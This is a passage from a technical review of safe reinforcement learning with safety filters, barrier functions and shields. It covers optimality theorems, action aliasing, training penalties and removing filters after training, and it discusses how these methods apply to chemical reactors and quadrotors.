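Adding the layer only after training was just as safe as training with it, but the errors in position, speed and attitude were about 70% to 80% larger. An unrestricted policy selects movements for a loop that it can't complete, and the layer corrects them one action at a time. Some of the gain from training with the layer may come from longer training, since that policy started from the unrestricted one.

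Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), address the opposite worry, that training behind a filter limits what a policy can achieve. They prove that it need not. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter sends to the process when the policy proposes a in state s. If φ can produce every safe action and no unsafe one, then

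max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

The best action a policy can propose to the filter therefore yields the same reward as the best safe action. A policy that is optimal with the filter in place performs as well as the best policy that never leaves the safe states, provided the same filter is kept during operation.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The filter blocks every action that could take the process out of its largest control-invariant set, and changes no other action.
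- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The process, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.
- The learning algorithm would also converge without the filter. The extended version of the paper adds that it must still explore enough behind the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drives to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a square of walls. One of the two filters simulates each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can still stop safely. The other uses a neural network's estimate of whether the state is safe. They used CPO and ordinary SAC for comparison, with runs that ended at the first violation.

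The simulating filter had no violations in any of its five training runs per task. The filter using a neural estimate had some, but fewer than either comparison policy. On the goal task, both filtered policies reached about the same final return as SAC, while CPO needed much more training to reach that level. On the circling task, the policy with the simulating filter had the highest return and learned fastest, because it lost no training time to crashes.

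These tasks are easy cases for the theorem because the goal and the circle lie inside the walls, so a car gains little by crossing them. In the MIT tests, the path goes outside the limits, so every safe policy has to sacrifice some performance. The theorem guarantees only that a filtered policy can match the best safe policy, and this guarantee doesn't cover how long training takes.

The count of zero violations excludes any that occurred while the filter was being trained. According to the extended version, the fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as the driving policies, and it presumably crashed often while learning. The MIT backup policy also learns from runs that may end in a violation. Both methods therefore need a simulator to train the filter before it can be used.

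A real filter will also block some safe actions, which can worsen performance. The vehicle with the hand-designed backup was trained in the same way as the one with the learned backup, but its smaller safe region led to a sideways error of 0.97 m instead of 0.53 m. The theorem is best read as a reason to enlarge the safe region, since it does not guarantee that a cautious filter will leave performance unchanged.

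### Proposed and executed actions

When a filter changes an action, the learning algorithm can update the critic with either the action the policy proposed or the one the filter applied. In the stirred tank at 354 K with 0.5 mol per litre, the barrier filter allowed coolant of at most 290 K, so the reactor would receive 290 K and respond in the same way whether the policy proposed 295, 305 or 315 K.

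If the critic learns from the proposed action, it estimates the value of proposing 305 K to a reactor with a filter. That value is valid as long as the filter stays in place, and Oh and colleagues train their policies this way. But the critic gives 295, 305 and 315 K the same value, so nothing moves the policy back towards 290 K. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

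If the critic learns from the executed action, its data for this state include 290 K but never 305 K, so its value for 305 K is a guess, as in offline learning. The policy update should therefore use the value of the corrected action. The MIT method does this by passing the learning signal back through the projection layer.

With a single actuator, this signal disappears whenever the filter acts. A small change in the proposal, say from 305 to 304 K, leaves the executed action at 290 K, so the calculated slope is zero. With several actuators, only the part of the slope that points across the limit disappears. Training through an exact projection would therefore probably help the stirred tank less than the quadrotor, because the tank's only input is its coolant temperature, while the quadrotor has four inputs.

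The usual remedy for both versions is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A proposal of 305 K is then penalised more than one of 295 K, so training favours proposals closer to 290 K. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such proportional penalties often did better than a constant penalty or none. In their own tests, aliasing was more harmful when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment, but with a suitable penalty, filtering inside the policy could match or outperform filtering in the environment.

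*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* combines these remedies. The critic learns from executed actions, and training penalizes the policy for proposing actions that the barrier filter would have to change, so the policy should depend less on the filter as training continues. In a cart-pole balancing task, the filtered policy had no violations and earned at least as much reward as unrestricted SAC.

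### Removing the filter after training

A policy trained behind a filter can be dangerous without it. When Yun and colleagues switched off the projection layer after training, the quadrotor exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 runs. At its highest point it was 0.49 m over on average, almost exactly the height of the forbidden loop. The policy had learned to aim for the top of the loop and rely on the layer to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling.

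Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tried to train policies that stay safe on their own. During training, a barrier filter corrects each action, and the reward also falls when the proposal breaks the barrier condition or differs from the corrected action. They tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Success with the filter in use | Success without the filter |
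|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection at all. It had probably never experienced a collision in training, so it had not learned to avoid one. Adding the barrier reward fixed most of this problem, but the failure rate was still about seven times as high without the filter as with it.

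The barrier reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When tested without a filter, the policy trained with both the reward and a filter succeeded in 92.7% of layouts, and the one trained with the reward alone succeeded in 91.9%, a difference that chance could explain. With random disturbances added to the movement, the success rates were 91.7% and 87.6%, so filtering during training may make a policy more robust.

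Yang and colleagues left out the filter for practical reasons. They also trained a humanoid robot, which has little computing time for each step and only noisy estimates of its position. It climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a runtime filter. BP and Dow helped fund the work, but there is less reason to remove the filter in their plants. A reactor controller that acts every few seconds has ample time for a calculation that takes a few milliseconds. Noisy estimates are a problem for reactors too, but removing the filter doesn't make them more accurate.

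A policy that rarely needs its filter is still worth having, because fewer corrections mean fewer sudden moves and the process is more likely to stay within its limits if the filter fails. Kushwaha and Biron recommend penalties or similar rewards during training and a hard filter during operation. Neither the MIT study nor *CBF-RL* tested exactly that combination. A plant that adopts it could check how much its safety depends on the filter by switching the filter off in the simulator after each training run and counting the violations.

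### What carries over to a reactor

The absence of violations in the MIT study depends on an exact model. The proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics, and the tests used the same equations as the projection layer, with no disturbances, measurement error or real hardware. Like the Safety Supervisor, the projection layer would let unsafe actions through if deposits weakened a reactor's cooling. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics as future work.

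Some findings hold even if the model is imperfect. A penalty smaller than the gain from a violation will fail on any process, and a policy that has learned to rely on a filter will be unsafe without it, whether or not the filter was exact. The failure rates, such as 70% for the learned multiplier, are specific to these machines and training settings, so they are weak evidence about a slow distillation column.

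The simulated backup could suit large processes because it avoids dividing the state space into cells. Yun and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to find the shift in the path grows with the cube of the number of state variables. For the 40-stage column, with 82 variables and a path of 100 points, that is about 55 million operations, which a computer can do in well under a second.

The safe end point is harder to transfer to reactors. The car in Safety Gymnasium can avoid collisions by stopping, but the contents of a reactor keep reacting after its feed is shut off. The batch polymerisation reactor also has no steady state during a batch, so the small starting region cannot be built around one.

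Once the feed is shut, the amount of monomer can only fall, so a batch that meets the 109 °C limit on adiabatic temperature at that moment will keep meeting it, provided that the assumed heat of reaction is right and the jacket adds no heat. Shutting the feed would then work as a backup policy for that limit, but not for the narrower range that protects product quality.

A shield can use a learned model instead of an exact one, but learning the model takes many episodes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a shield based on a model learned during training with one based on the true model. The two shields had similar numbers of violations in most of the test environments, and an unshielded policy with a strong penalty was generally less safe. But the learned model improved most at its first update, after 1,000 episodes. A plant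 that makes three batches a day would need almost a year to collect that many.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* learns its model from recorded data and tightens the barrier condition by a margin based on prediction errors in held-out data. On simulated walking and running robots, these errors were large and the filter often had to relax the condition, so violations remained. The size of the margin was a sign of this problem before training began. Engineers could make the same check with a reactor's operating records, although these seldom include the conditions leading up to a runaway.
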